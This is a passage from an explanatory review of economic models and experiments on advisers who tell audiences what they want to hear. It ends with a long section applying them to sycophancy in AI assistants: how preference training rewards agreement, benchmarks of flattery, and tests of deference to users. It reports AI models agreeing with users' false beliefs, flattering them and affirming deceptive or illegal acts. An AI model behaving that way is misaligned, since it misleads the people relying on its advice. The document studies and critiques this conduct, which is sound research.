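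*Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) reverses Morris's result by adding a third meeting and a type of expert who always tells the truth. In this model, experts know the state. A biased expert may want to pass for a truthful one early on, which means saying "avoid" when "avoid" is true. A good expert can then distinguish herself by falsely saying "buy". She gives worse advice today to show that she is not a biased expert building trust.

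Chen and Ishida prove that this cannot happen with only two meetings, even if some experts are truthful. At the last meeting, good and truthful experts behave identically, so a strategic expert at the first meeting has no reason to prefer one reputation to the other. With three meetings, it happens only under certain conditions, one of which is that biased experts want strongly enough to imitate truthful ones. When it happens, an unpopular statement is not a reliable sign of blunt honesty. It can still benefit the audience by revealing early who is biased.

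### The mechanic nobody hires

An audience that suspects bias can also stop asking for advice. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models a market in which the expert's wish to look honest destroys all the gains from trade. The expert is a car mechanic who both diagnoses the problem and does the repair.

Suppose a car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair is worth 100 to the motorist, and the wrong one costs her 150. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Each motorist comes only once and knows which repairs earlier customers got, but not whether they needed them.

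A bad mechanic is wrong half the time, so hiring one loses the motorist 25 on average, while hiring an honest one is worth 100. If motorists expect a good mechanic to be honest, they will hire a mechanic as long as the probability that he is bad is no more than 80%. An honest mechanic replaces half the engines and a bad one replaces all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. If the probability starts at 1%, nine replacements in a row raise it to 84%, and nobody will hire him again.

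Suppose a good mechanic has replaced eight engines in a row, all of which needed replacing, and his ninth customer also needs a new engine. If he replaces it, he gains 100 and goes out of business. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses 150 but proves that he is not bad. If motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, he will choose the tune-up when he values each future job at more than about 71% of the one before it.

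The ninth motorist can work out that a good mechanic will give her a tune-up whatever her car needs. That is worth −25 to her, and so is hiring a bad mechanic, so she stays away. An eighth engine replacement would therefore end his business, so he would do a tune-up for the eighth motorist, and she stays away too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier motorist, back to the first, so nobody hires the mechanic even though there is a 99% chance that he is good. Wolitzky (2024) gives the formal version in *Reputation in Markets*. Without the assumption that motorists always hire a mechanic known to be good, some may hire him occasionally, but his average payoff still falls toward zero as he becomes more patient.

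Whether the bad type is fixed or strategic makes little difference here, unlike in Morris's model. Chen and Ishida note that Ely and Välimäki considered both cases and reached essentially the same conclusion for each.

It matters more that each motorist comes only once. The ninth motorist would help later ones by testing the mechanic, but she would bear the loss herself. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when everyone has long-run objectives. The owner of a fleet of taxis, for example, could accept an occasional bad repair to find out whether a mechanic was worth keeping.

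*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) sets out the conditions for this problem to arise. Customers must be able to stay away, and when they do, no one learns more about the expert. The behaviour that attracts them must sometimes look like a bad expert's, as a justified engine replacement does. The expert must also be able to avoid looking bad by doing something that serves the customer poorly. Letting motorists see how earlier repairs turned out does not solve the problem unless this information is perfectly accurate. However, a good mechanic can avoid the problem if he can afford a gift large enough to make him worth hiring even when he ignores what the car needs, because a bad mechanic in this model never gives one.

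Mechanics who always do the right repair help less than truthful experts do in the newspaper model. In the example, if at least 20% of mechanics were honest in this way, motorists would hire one whatever the others did. But Ely and colleagues find that a small number is not enough, even if bad mechanics are equally rare. The honest mechanic also replaces engines when needed, so a strategic mechanic is still tempted to do an unnecessary tune-up to prove he is not bad. As Wolitzky explains, when honest and bad mechanics are both very rare, the honest must be vastly more common than the bad to save the market.

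The disliked type can also be incompetent rather than biased. *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025) studies recommenders who may lack expertise and one consumer who buys repeatedly. The uninformed recommender's concern for reputation never benefits the consumer, and a strong enough concern can make the market collapse. Having a long-lived consumer does not prevent this collapse, although it could in Ely and Välimäki's mechanic model.

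### Which type sends the message most?

In all these models, the audience reads a message by asking which type sends it most. More exactly, it compares how often the experts it is looking for send the message with how often the ones it wants to avoid do:

odds of a good type after the message = odds before × (how often good types send it / how often bad types send it)

The honest expert in the first example says R 70% of the time. Flatterers say R more often, so hearing it is evidence that an expert is a flatterer rather than honest. Contrarians and guessers say R less often, so when they are the alternative, hearing it makes the expert more likely to be honest.

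*Your Reputation is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like to Be* (1998) describes building a reputation as separating oneself from a bad type instead of imitating an admirable one. Wolitzky objects that this distinction fails when there are more than two types, because an expert can do both at once. An expert who says L may be trying to look different from a flatterer, similar to a truthful expert, or both.

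To apply the rule, the audience also needs a good idea of how common each type is. Suppose the 30% with fixed rules include both flatterers and contrarians, and the others are honest. An adviser then earns the same reputation by saying L or R when there are 21% flatterers and 9% contrarians. With 20% flatterers, saying R earns the better reputation, and with 22%, saying L does. A client could hardly estimate the proportions that closely, and neither could an adviser trying to guess which word would impress the client.

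## Do people in experiments tell others what they want to hear?

Outside the laboratory, nobody can easily check what an adviser found or what her client suspects about her. In an experiment, researchers can decide what each sender knows and how she earns money, then compare every message with the truth.

### Paying people to seem truthful

In the main experiment of *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler gave senders the right answer to a political question and let them choose whether to pass it on. One question was whether undocumented immigrants in Texas committed violent felonies at a higher or lower rate than US citizens there, whose rate was given as 213 per 100,000. The right answer was "lower", because the rate for undocumented immigrants was 96. Thaler assumed that Republicans would rather believe "higher" and Democrats "lower". Another version of the question used 90 instead of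 213, so the right answer was "higher", the one Republicans were assumed to prefer.

The participants were 750 American social media users, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, including those who only leaned toward a party. Half of the participants were receivers and half were senders. Receivers said how likely they thought each answer was, then rated how likely each possible message was to be true. Thaler paid about a third of the senders according to how truthful the receiver rated their messages. For another third, pay did not depend on the messages.

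Senders who earned money for seeming truthful told the truth less often. Unpaid senders chose the false message about 21% of the time, and payment raised this by 7.3 percentage points. Among unpaid senders, 43% never sent a false message, compared with 21% of paid senders. Paid senders were also 7.1 percentage points more likely to lie when the falsehood suited the receiver's party than when the truth did. Unpaid senders showed almost no such difference.

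A receiver's party is a clue to his prior, so these senders might have been matching what he already believed. To separate the effect of party from that of the prior, Thaler asked each sender to choose a message for every prior the receiver might have stated, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The 7.1 points therefore come from comparing Democrats and Republicans who stated the same prior. Their actual beliefs could still differ somewhat because priors were rounded to the nearest 10, but Thaler calculates that they would have to differ by 29 points, on average, to explain the whole effect.

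Paid senders also conformed to receivers' prior beliefs. They were about 25 percentage points more likely to lie to a receiver who was certain of the false answer than to one who was certain of the true answer. For unpaid senders the difference was 6 points, which could be chance. Senders could not see the receiver's prior on some further questions, which asked whether quotations from Joe Biden and Donald Trump were accurate. On these questions, the effect of the receiver's party on paid senders rose to 21 points, probably because they used it to guess what he believed.

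### How hopes can rule out honesty

In Thaler's model, the sender knows the state, gets some satisfaction from telling the truth, and gains in proportion to the receiver's rating of how likely her message is to be true. Suppose the receiver is 70% sure of R, follows Bayes' rule and expects every sender to be honest. He will rate any message as 100% likely to be true, even if it is L, because he knows that the sender knows the answer. She gains nothing by lying, so an honest equilibrium always exists with Bayesian receivers, whatever their prior. As in the reputation game, "everyone says R" can also be an equilibrium, if senders value honesty at less than the 70 rating points that R then gets.

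A receiver's prior also matters if he suspects that some senders lie. Suppose he thinks that senders give the right answer 80% of the time. By the same calculation as for the adviser's research, he thinks the message R is 90% likely to be true and the message L 63% likely, so a sender who knows that L is true gains 27 points by saying R. This may be why Thaler's paid senders conformed to priors. Their receivers did doubt them. On average, receivers rated messages that suited their own party as 60% likely to be true, and messages that did not as 49% likely.

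*Motivated reasoning* means distorting one's beliefs toward what one would like to be true. Suppose receivers would like R to be true, so they add 15 points to their rating of R and take 15 off their rating of L. If every sender is honest, R earns 100%, since a rating can't go any higher, and L earns 85%. A sender who knows that L is true can gain 15 points by lying, and will do so if honesty is worth less than that to her. In general, honesty is an equilibrium only if

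*τ* ≥ *γλ*/2

where *τ* is the value she puts on telling the truth, *γ* is the value of a 100% rating, and *λ*/2 is the amount by which the receiver's hopes shift his rating. The prior does not appear in this condition. Rational receivers with strong priors may or may not end up with conforming senders, depending on the equilibrium, but strong enough hopes leave no honest equilibrium at all.

In the model, the sender and receiver can also disagree about how biased the receiver is. If the receiver thinks his bias is small and assumes the sender agrees, he expects honesty, but a sender who thinks his bias is large lies. Senders in the experiment predicted that receivers with a prior of 50% would rate a welcome message 30 points higher than an unwelcome one. The actual gap among receivers matched with paid senders was 11 points, and part of that came from the receivers' priors. With these numbers,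 receivers in the model expect honesty but senders lie when a 100% rating is worth between 6.7 and 17.5 times as much to the sender as telling the truth.

Receivers did not notice how the payment affected senders' messages. Thaler told them how their sender earned money, and they had all practised as senders themselves, yet they rated paid senders 0.3 points higher than unpaid ones. They did respond to the sender's party, rating messages from their own party 6 points higher. In the 2025 version of the paper, Thaler again describes receivers as naive about the incentive. Unlike the audiences in most of the models, these receivers did not discount the extra lies, so the lies could mislead them.

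The remaining third of the senders competed to be rated more truthful than a rival over the whole experiment. They lied only 2.7 points more than unpaid senders, which could be chance, and the receiver's party hardly affected them, though these estimates are imprecise. This payment is closer to a general reputation for honesty than payment for each message, so the main result may apply better to people who want approval for a particular post than to people who want to be trusted in general.

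### Betting on a computer's messages

A rational receiver could also favour messages that suit his party. As in Morris's model, he might suspect senders of a bias, here against his party, and so believe them more when they said something in its favour. To rule this out, Thaler ran a second experiment in which a computer wrote the messages.

Each of 50 receivers first gave a number he thought was equally likely to be above or below the right answer. The computer then showed him two messages, one saying the answer was higher than his number and the other saying it was lower, and he said which was more likely to be true. Since he had just said that both were equally likely, a preference for the welcome one suggests motivated reasoning. Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, used a test of this kind and found politically motivated reasoning about immigration, crime, climate change and gun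 laws, among other subjects. In the second experiment, receivers thought the welcome message more likely to be true 38% of the time, the unwelcome one 29% of the time, and the two equally likely the rest of the time.

Thaler then told 500 senders the right answers and asked them to choose one of the computer's two messages. About half of them earned more if the receiver had believed the message they chose. These senders were 14.5 points more likely to choose the false message when it suited the receiver's party than when the truth did, while the others showed no such tendency. Payment raised false choices overall by about 8 points. (Thaler's introduction gives 8.5, and the regression that allows for senders' age, education and other traits gives 7.8.)

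This is good evidence that senders expect motivated reasoning and try to profit from it. It is weaker evidence about lying, because the receivers never saw what the senders chose, so senders who picked the false message deceived nobody and were only betting on another person's mistake.

On every political question, between 56% and 63% of senders also accepted a slightly lower payoff to be sure of seeing the receiver's party. Fewer than half did so on questions unrelated to politics. Senders who wanted this information chose false messages 41% of the time, compared with 30% for the rest.

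### Avoiding what a biased expert would say

Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, had 80 students at Indiana University play experts and clients. One of two projects, A or B, was worth $10 to the client and the other was worth nothing, and the expert knew which was which. After hearing her recommendation, the client could choose either project or take an alternative worth a random amount between $0 and $10. If he took the alternative, the expert earned nothing.

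An unbiased expert earned $8 whichever project the client chose, while a biased one earned $10 for A and $5 for B. In one version of the game, half the experts were biased and clients could not tell which. If biased experts always recommend A and unbiased ones are honest, a recommendation of A is right two thirds of the time and a recommendation of B is always right. A client who understands this would always accept B, but would accept A only if his alternative were worth less than about $6.67. An unbiased expert who knows that A is better would therefore expect to earn $5.33 by recommending A and $8 by recommending B.

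The table gives results for the last five of the ten rounds of each version.

| Version of the game | Recommended A when B was better | Recommended B when A was better | Clients who accepted A | Clients who accepted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experts unbiased | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| All experts biased toward A | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Half biased, clients can't tell: biased experts | 56% | 19% | 52% (both kinds of expert) | 72% (both kinds of expert) |
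| Half biased, clients can't tell: unbiased experts | 13% | 51% | 52% (both kinds of expert) | 72% (both kinds of expert) |
| All experts unbiased, B worth at most $5 | 62% | 3% | 58% | 45% |

When clients couldn't tell who was biased, unbiased experts falsely recommended B 51% of the time, compared with 10% when clients knew that every expert was unbiased. They learned to do this over the ten rounds. This supports Morris's claim that honest people avoid messages that make them look biased, but their motive differed from that of Morris's good adviser, who cares about the client's later decisions. These experts wanted the client to accept a project straight away, and "unbiased" meant only that they did not care which project it was.

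In the last row of the table, B was worth only $5 even when it was the better project, so clients leaned toward A before they heard any advice. The experts earned $8 from either project, and when B was better they recommended A 62% of the time. This is close to telling clients what they want to hear, but it doesn't test conformity to a prior, because clients favoured A for what it could be worth to them and not because they thought it more likely to be the better project.

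When clients knew that every expert was biased, they discounted the advice too much. They accepted 45% of recommendations for A, although accepting 68% would have earned them the most. When they couldn't tell who was biased, they accepted 72% of recommendations for B, slightly more than the best rate of 66%, and they trusted B more in later rounds. They seem to have understood why a biased expert would lie but not why an unbiased one would. Chung and Harbaugh are cautious about this result because they ran only four sessions and treat each as a single observation, but the main differences in how experts lied appeared in all four. All the students played the versions in the same order, so biased experts may have lied more in the mixed version partly because they had already practised.

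The experts also varied widely in how often they lied. When lying paid, seven of the 40 lied at least 80% of the time, and eight lied less than 20% of the time. This fits the models in which some experts are truthful or dislike lying. Clients benefited from this reluctance, earning about $27 on average. They would have earned $20 if they had ignored all advice, and about $37.50 if every expert had been honest and clients had responded as well as possible.

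### What people say in public

People in Loury's account of self-censorship state their own opinions, which none of these senders did. Luca Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, compared what college students said about sensitive social and political subjects in public and in private. Their public answers differed from their private ones and were less informative. Audiences only partly took this into account.

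This result supports Thaler's model less than it supports models such as Loury's and Bernheim's, in which people care what others infer about them. The students had no facts to report, so listeners were judging the speaker rather than the truth of a statement.

### Choosing the adviser who agrees

Senders have a reason to conform if audiences choose advisers who agree with them. In *‘Identify the Expert’*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023) tested whether people choose such advisers even when they earn money for choosing the more accurate one. Their participants, a representative sample from England and Wales, answered ten economics questions with two possible answers each. They also saw the answers of two computerised advisers. The Expert always gave the answer that most academic economists considered correct. The Populist always gave the more popular answer from a pilot study,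 which was correct for only four of the questions.

Participants knew how both advisers worked but not which was which. They then picked one to answer the questions for them and earned money for each correct answer. Significantly fewer than half picked the Expert, so they would have done better by choosing at random.

In this experiment, agreement can be a reason to distrust an adviser. Suppose a participant thinks she has a 60% chance of being right on each question and knows that 70% of people give the popular answer. She should expect to agree with the Expert on about six of the ten questions and with the Populist on about seven. If she agrees with one adviser on eight and the other on five, the formula that Alysandratos and colleagues use gives a 79% chance that the first is the Populist. Only someone who knows a lot of economics should choose the adviser who agrees with her more.

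In a second version, participants also learned how many questions they had answered correctly, so they could identify the Expert without estimating any probabilities. If a participant got four right, the Expert, who is always right, must agree with her on exactly four. An adviser who agrees with her on eight must be the Populist. More participants chose the Expert in this version, but still fewer than half. The increase suggests that overconfidence was part of the problem.

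A third version showed each participant another person's answers and score instead of her own. If people chose the Populist because they liked an adviser who agreed with them, they should have done better in this version, but they did no better than in the second.

The first version fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's explanation that people who want accuracy trust sources that agree with them. The other two fit it less well because participants no longer needed their own opinions to identify the Expert. Many seem to have treated agreement as a sign of accuracy without working out whether it was. An adviser who wants to be chosen could therefore benefit from repeating popular opinions, even if her audience wants accuracy and knows that some advisers do this. The advisers were computers with fixed rules, so the experiment does not show whether human advisers would take advantage of this.

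### Small stakes and single meetings

Participants in Thaler's main experiment had little money at stake. Ten of the 750 won a bonus of either $10 or $100, and their chance of getting the larger one depended on a single randomly chosen response, so raising a receiver's rating by 10 points was worth about a cent on average. That was enough to make some people lie, which suggests that many senders put a low value on honesty in this setting. A false answer about crime rates also does the receiver little harm, and senders might be more careful with a patient's diagnosis or a client's savings. The model predicts more lying as ratings become more valuable, but receivers might become more suspicious if they knew a sender had thousands of dollars at stake.

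The participants also could not build reputations with each other. Thaler's receivers learned the right answers only at the end, so a sender could not lose their trust by being caught. In Chung and Harbaugh's experiment, each client met each expert once in every version of the game, without knowing the expert's identity. These experiments therefore don't test models that depend on future meetings, such as those of Sobel's enemy, Morris's good adviser and the mechanic.

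Thaler thinks that with repetition, senders might go on telling receivers what they hope to hear, or receivers might learn from past messages and stop being naive. An earlier experiment with a similar pair of advisers, *The Expert and the Charlatan* (2020), gives some idea of how fast people learn. Participants found out the correct answer after each question, so they could see which adviser had been right. Their choices improved, but "only slowly and partially".

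## Do these models explain why AI assistants agree with users?

An AI assistant is closer to a behavioural type than to a strategic one, and resembles the computerised advisers in the last of those experiments, which followed fixed rules. Once a company releases a language model, the numbers that determine its answers normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. If the client with the shares tells an assistant that he expects a rise, it may agree with him, but it earns no tip for agreeing and loses nothing if he never comes back.

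The assistant's rule differs from that of a flatterer who always says R, because the assistant may agree with a client who expects R and also with one who expects L. A client who knew the rule could still learn from the assistant's answers. Suppose the assistant knows the state, always confirms a correct opinion and agrees with a mistaken one 30% of the time. A client who is 70% sure of R should be 89% sure after hearing R, and certain of L after hearing L.

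It is the company that responds to incentives, by choosing how to train the model and when to replace it. One has to look at the training to find out whether something like an approval payoff produces the rule.

### How training on ratings rewards agreement

A language model first learns to predict text. Companies then usually train it on people's preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its standard form, it has three steps:

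1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and human raters compare them in pairs and pick the better one.
2. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to score responses so that the gap between two scores predicts which one raters will prefer.
3. The company adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

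Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what the third step does to a slight preference for agreement. If all the agreeing responses to a prompt have one score and all the correcting responses another, their formula reduces to

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(*β* × score gap)

where *β* measures how hard the company pushes for high scores. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with it 20% of the time before this training. Raters prefer the agreeing response in 60% of comparisons, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 in its favour, and each unit of *β* multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. With *β* at 1, the model agrees 27% of the time. With *β* at 5, it agrees 65% of the time, although the raters' preference is as mild as before.

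The score, like the client's tip for R, depends on the message and not on what the message reveals about the sender. However, the person in the client's role is a rater, who may never meet the user who later acts on the advice.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues provided early evidence in 2023 that raters reward agreement. According to Shapira and colleagues, raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. There are two plausible reasons. A rater may like a response that seems supportive of the user, which is an approval payoff in the strict sense. Or the rater may want accuracy but share the user's mistake, so the agreeing response looks correct. The rater is then like Prendergast's manager, who can only compare advice with his own opinion. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second effect is strongest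 when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, but they did not test this.

Training can reduce agreement even when raters usually prefer it. Suppose agreeing responses beat nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time, but lose to the tenth 99% of the time. Agreeing responses still win 54% of comparisons overall, but corrections have a higher average score, so a small amount of training makes agreement rarer. Agreement also stays less common after training if the model rarely agreed to begin with. If the model had agreed with the false belief 1% of the time instead of 20%, a *β* of 5 would have raised this only to 7%.

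Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 responses to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they generated several new responses and kept the one with the highest score, the model agreed with the user's wrong answer more often on those questions and less often on the others.

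A company could subtract a fixed amount from the score of every response that endorses a false belief. In the example above, a deduction of 0.41 would keep agreement at 20% whatever the value of *β*. But the company would need to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect subtle endorsements of them.

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after users noticed that it took their side on almost anything. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* gives the example of a risky business idea that the model would find a way to support. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI explained that training had given too much weight to short-term signals of what users liked. This is the company's own diagnosis, not the result of a controlled experiment, but it is what we would expect if the model had an approval payoff. The complaints led OpenAI to replace the model, which kept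 agreeing with users until then.

### How sycophantic current models are

Newer models still tend to side with the user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a test of 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers told the models which way people were initially leaning on a decision, then counted the considerations each model gave for and against that leaning. Every model gave more for than against, and on average every model also agreed with the participants and flattered them. The researchers found no upward trend in sycophancy over time, and about three quarters of the models were less sycophantic than a baseline that averaged GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Some of the support may be deserved, since people often lean toward the better option for good reasons.

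A comparison with human advisers partly addresses that objection. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal acts.

Rankings of individual models are less reliable. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ten models responded to descriptions of conflicts, and average sycophancy was low to moderate. Doubao Seed 1.8, GLM 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the most sycophantic, while GPT 5.4, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower. Many models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than workplace ones. But Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026) that one earlier benchmark ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it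 tested and another ranked it as the least. The first benchmark measured whether models gave up factual answers under pressure, and the second measured how they responded to people seeking personal advice.

The same difference makes developers' claims harder to interpret. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said its changes had reduced sycophancy, yet the model was still substantially sycophantic on the advice benchmark. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, and 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophantic, especially softened criticism and a reassuring tone.

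Raphaël Raux, Rui Zuo and Sinan Aral, whose MIT project LaMontagne describes, distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. *Numerical* sycophancy moves the answer toward the user's belief, while *verbal* sycophancy adds flattery or reassurance. Only the first is conformity in the sense of the R and L example. An assistant that says "great question, but the shares will probably fall" flatters the client but still tells him L. The project's first stage is to measure both kinds in leading models.

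The way people access a model may also affect how much it agrees with them. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares answers from chat products and developer interfaces. One of its tests presents the same quarrel from each side in turn. If the assistant finds the narrator blameless both times, it must be following the speaker, and researchers can establish this without deciding who was right.

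### When agreeing is reasonable

A user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose an assistant is 63% sure of L, and a user whose independent judgement is right 70% of the time says R. By Bayes' rule, the assistant should put R at 58% and agree with the user. If the user were right only 60% of the time, it should put R at only 47%, and agreeing would be conformity. With two possible answers, the assistant should switch only if the user's reliability exceeds its own confidence.

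A benchmark that counts every change of answer as sycophancy therefore overstates how common sycophancy is. *SycEval* tested three models in 2025 and classed 58% of cases as sycophantic, but the model changed to a correct answer in 44% of all cases and to a wrong one in only 15%.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish models that treat an opinion as evidence from models that defer to the user, by changing who holds the opinion. They asked models to estimate the probability that a conversation would end a certain way, that an action was moral and that a culture would accept it. In one version of each prompt nobody gave an opinion, in another a named stranger did, and in a third the user did. If models treat opinions only as evidence, and the user is no better informed than the stranger, the last two versions should produce the same probabilities.

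Every model that Atwell and colleagues report shifted its probabilities more when the user held the opinion than when a stranger did, but the difference varied widely. For GPT-4o mini, the average shifts would raise a probability from 50% to 58% when the stranger held the opinion and to 60% when the user did, so most of the shift did not depend on the user holding it. The extra shift for the user was about as small for Claude Haiku 4.5. For the smallest Llama model, with a billion parameters, the extra shift alone would raise a probability from 50% to 76%.

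Atwell and colleagues also checked each answer against Bayes' rule, using the model's own stated prior and its own estimates of how likely the evidence was. The user's opinion generally increased the error of models that were already overreacting to the evidence and reduced the error of those that were underreacting, where deference happened to offset the underreaction. But this check gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence, so a justified response to a well-informed user would also count as an error.

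A model's uncertainty matters too. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models medical, economics and business questions up to 100 times each to see how consistently they answered. They then asked each model to choose between its original answer and a new option that was always wrong. The table shows how often models switched.

| Questions | GPT-5.4, same answer every time | GPT-5.4, answers varied | Average of seven models, same answer every time | Average of seven models, answers varied |
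|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Guo and colleagues call the switches by consistent models "pure sycophancy" and attribute the additional switching by the others to uncertainty. One would expect that increase from reasonable updating. The label "pure sycophancy" is doubtful, because the prompt behind these figures only told the model to consider an alternative, without saying that the user believed it. A model can also give the same answer 100 times without being sure that it is right. In further tests, models generally switched more often when the new option was more plausible, or when it came from an attending physician or a panel of senior economists.

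### Does it matter who is listening?

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports the test most relevant to the game-theory models. Two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were given factual questions they could answer correctly, along with a claim that a wrong answer was right. The AI models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, as in *BASIL*. But they followed it far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, and the better the source's stated record of accuracy, the more often they did so. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

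The researchers then varied the audience. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. A sender who agrees to please the user should stop agreeing when the user can't see the message. The college students in Braghieri's study gave different answers in public and in private. The models followed the user's false claim about equally often in both conditions, although separate checks confirmed that they could distinguish the two.

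This is evidence against treating a released model as a strategic sender that seeks the current user's approval. The evidence is not strong, because in both conditions the researchers also told the models that only factual accuracy would count, which may have removed any reason to please the user. The result also does not count against the explanation from training. If raters rewarded agreement, the model may have learned to give users' claims too much weight, and that habit would persist when the user is not looking.

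To separate updating from conformity, a test has to keep the reliability of a claim fixed and change only who makes it or who will see the answer. It should also include correct claims, since a model that ignores everyone would otherwise get a perfect score. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* calls the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones "correction selectivity".

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that a model that agrees less with users can also be less likely to accept claims from a credible source. On a mixture of right and wrong claims, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When a credible source made the claims, Opus 5 adopted 27% of them and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Instructions to resist the user's opinions also made models less likely to accept the source's.

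Agreeing with mistaken users and accepting claims from reliable sources seem to depend partly on the same weights. In two small open models, researchers set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to agreement with mistaken users. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, while their general abilities remained largely intact. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same. They found no consistent sign that flattery or excessive moral support depends on these weights, so this explanation may apply only to factual agreement.

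### Language models in Crawford and Sobel's game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues instructed four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to act as strategic senders in Crawford and Sobel's game. They told the models the true state, the bias and the payoffs, and collected 12,000 messages. The audience has no opinion for the sender to echo, so the game tests how models handle a conflict of interest, not whether they are sycophantic.

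In equilibrium, a sender with a bias of 0.12 can send only two distinct messages, such as "low" and "high". The AI models nearly always gave a precise number, roughly the true state plus the bias. Their messages carried between 1.8 and 4.2 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows, depending on the bias. At a bias of 0.12, a client who learned to correct for the exaggeration would have an average squared error of 0.010, compared with 0.035 in equilibrium. Telling the AI models to maximise their own payoff, rather than stressing honesty to them, made almost no difference.

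The models thus took the first step of strategic reasoning but did not account for a client who learns to correct for the bias. Human senders also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed all 15 checks of whether it understood the game, but Llama 3.3 passed only one, so its exaggeration may not have been strategic. All four models are now old, and none had a chance to learn from the client's responses.

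### Paying for surprisingly common answers

If approval in training causes sycophancy, a different payoff might reduce it. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, replaced approval with the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys whose correct answers nobody can check. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how often others will give each answer. The respondent then earns

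ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

plus a second score that is higher the closer the prediction is to the actual shares. (The average is a geometric mean.) An answer therefore pays when it is more common than people expected.

Respondents do better by answering honestly because people tend to expect an opinion to be more common if they hold it themselves. Suppose that either 80% or 40% of honest respondents would say "true", and that both cases are equally likely. Someone who thinks "true" expects 67% of the others to say "true", while someone who thinks "false" expects 50% to say it. If the actual share is 80%, the average prediction is 63%, so everyone who said "true" earns ln(0.80/0.63), or 0.24. A respondent who thinks "false" does not know which case he is in, but if the others are honest, he can expect to earn 0.11 by saying "false" and to lose 0.19 by saying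 "true" to please somebody.

Mytsyk and colleagues treat 64 responses from one model to the same prompt as the respondents. Their proofs require three assumptions:

- The responses behave like Bayesian respondents. Each has a private signal drawn independently from the model's underlying belief, they share a prior about that belief, and no answer is impossible.
- Different signals lead to different beliefs about what the other responses will be.
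- With some probability, a response repeats the user's view whatever its signal is. Otherwise, it reports its signal honestly.

Under these assumptions, a sycophantic response earns a lower reward on average than an honest one if the group is large enough. If every response repeats the user's view and predicts that all the others will too, they all earn zero reward. But the proof only compares rewards and does not establish that training will lead to honesty. A group in which every response reversed its honest answer would earn as much as a truthful group.

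In a test on 100 true/false questions, a user's opinion changed 23% of the answers from SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters. The method reduced this share to 4% and raised the model's accuracy when users gave an opinion from 80% to 93%. Three of four other small models showed no significant improvement on the same questions. Training SmolLM3 on examples with known correct answers reduced the share of changed answers to 1% and took about one eightieth of the computation. The truth serum is therefore mainly of interest where nobody knows the correct answers.

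The theory doesn't fully account for the results either. In theory, rewarding only the predictions should not affect the choice of answer, but it worked nearly as well as the full score. The third assumption, that sycophancy changes the final answer but not the model's belief, is also questionable. Experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad suggest that the model gives the user's claim too much weight while working out the answer. If so, all 64 responses would share the distorted belief, and the truth serum would reward them for reporting it.

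### Human experts and trained models

The approval models apply best to AI assistants, because they assume only that the reward depends on the message. They also predict that a moderate tip will sway only the less informed experts. Similarly, language models give in to users more often when their answers vary. The causes may differ, though. An unsure expert expects less benefit from honesty, while a language model that sometimes agrees with users before training gives the training more agreement to reinforce.

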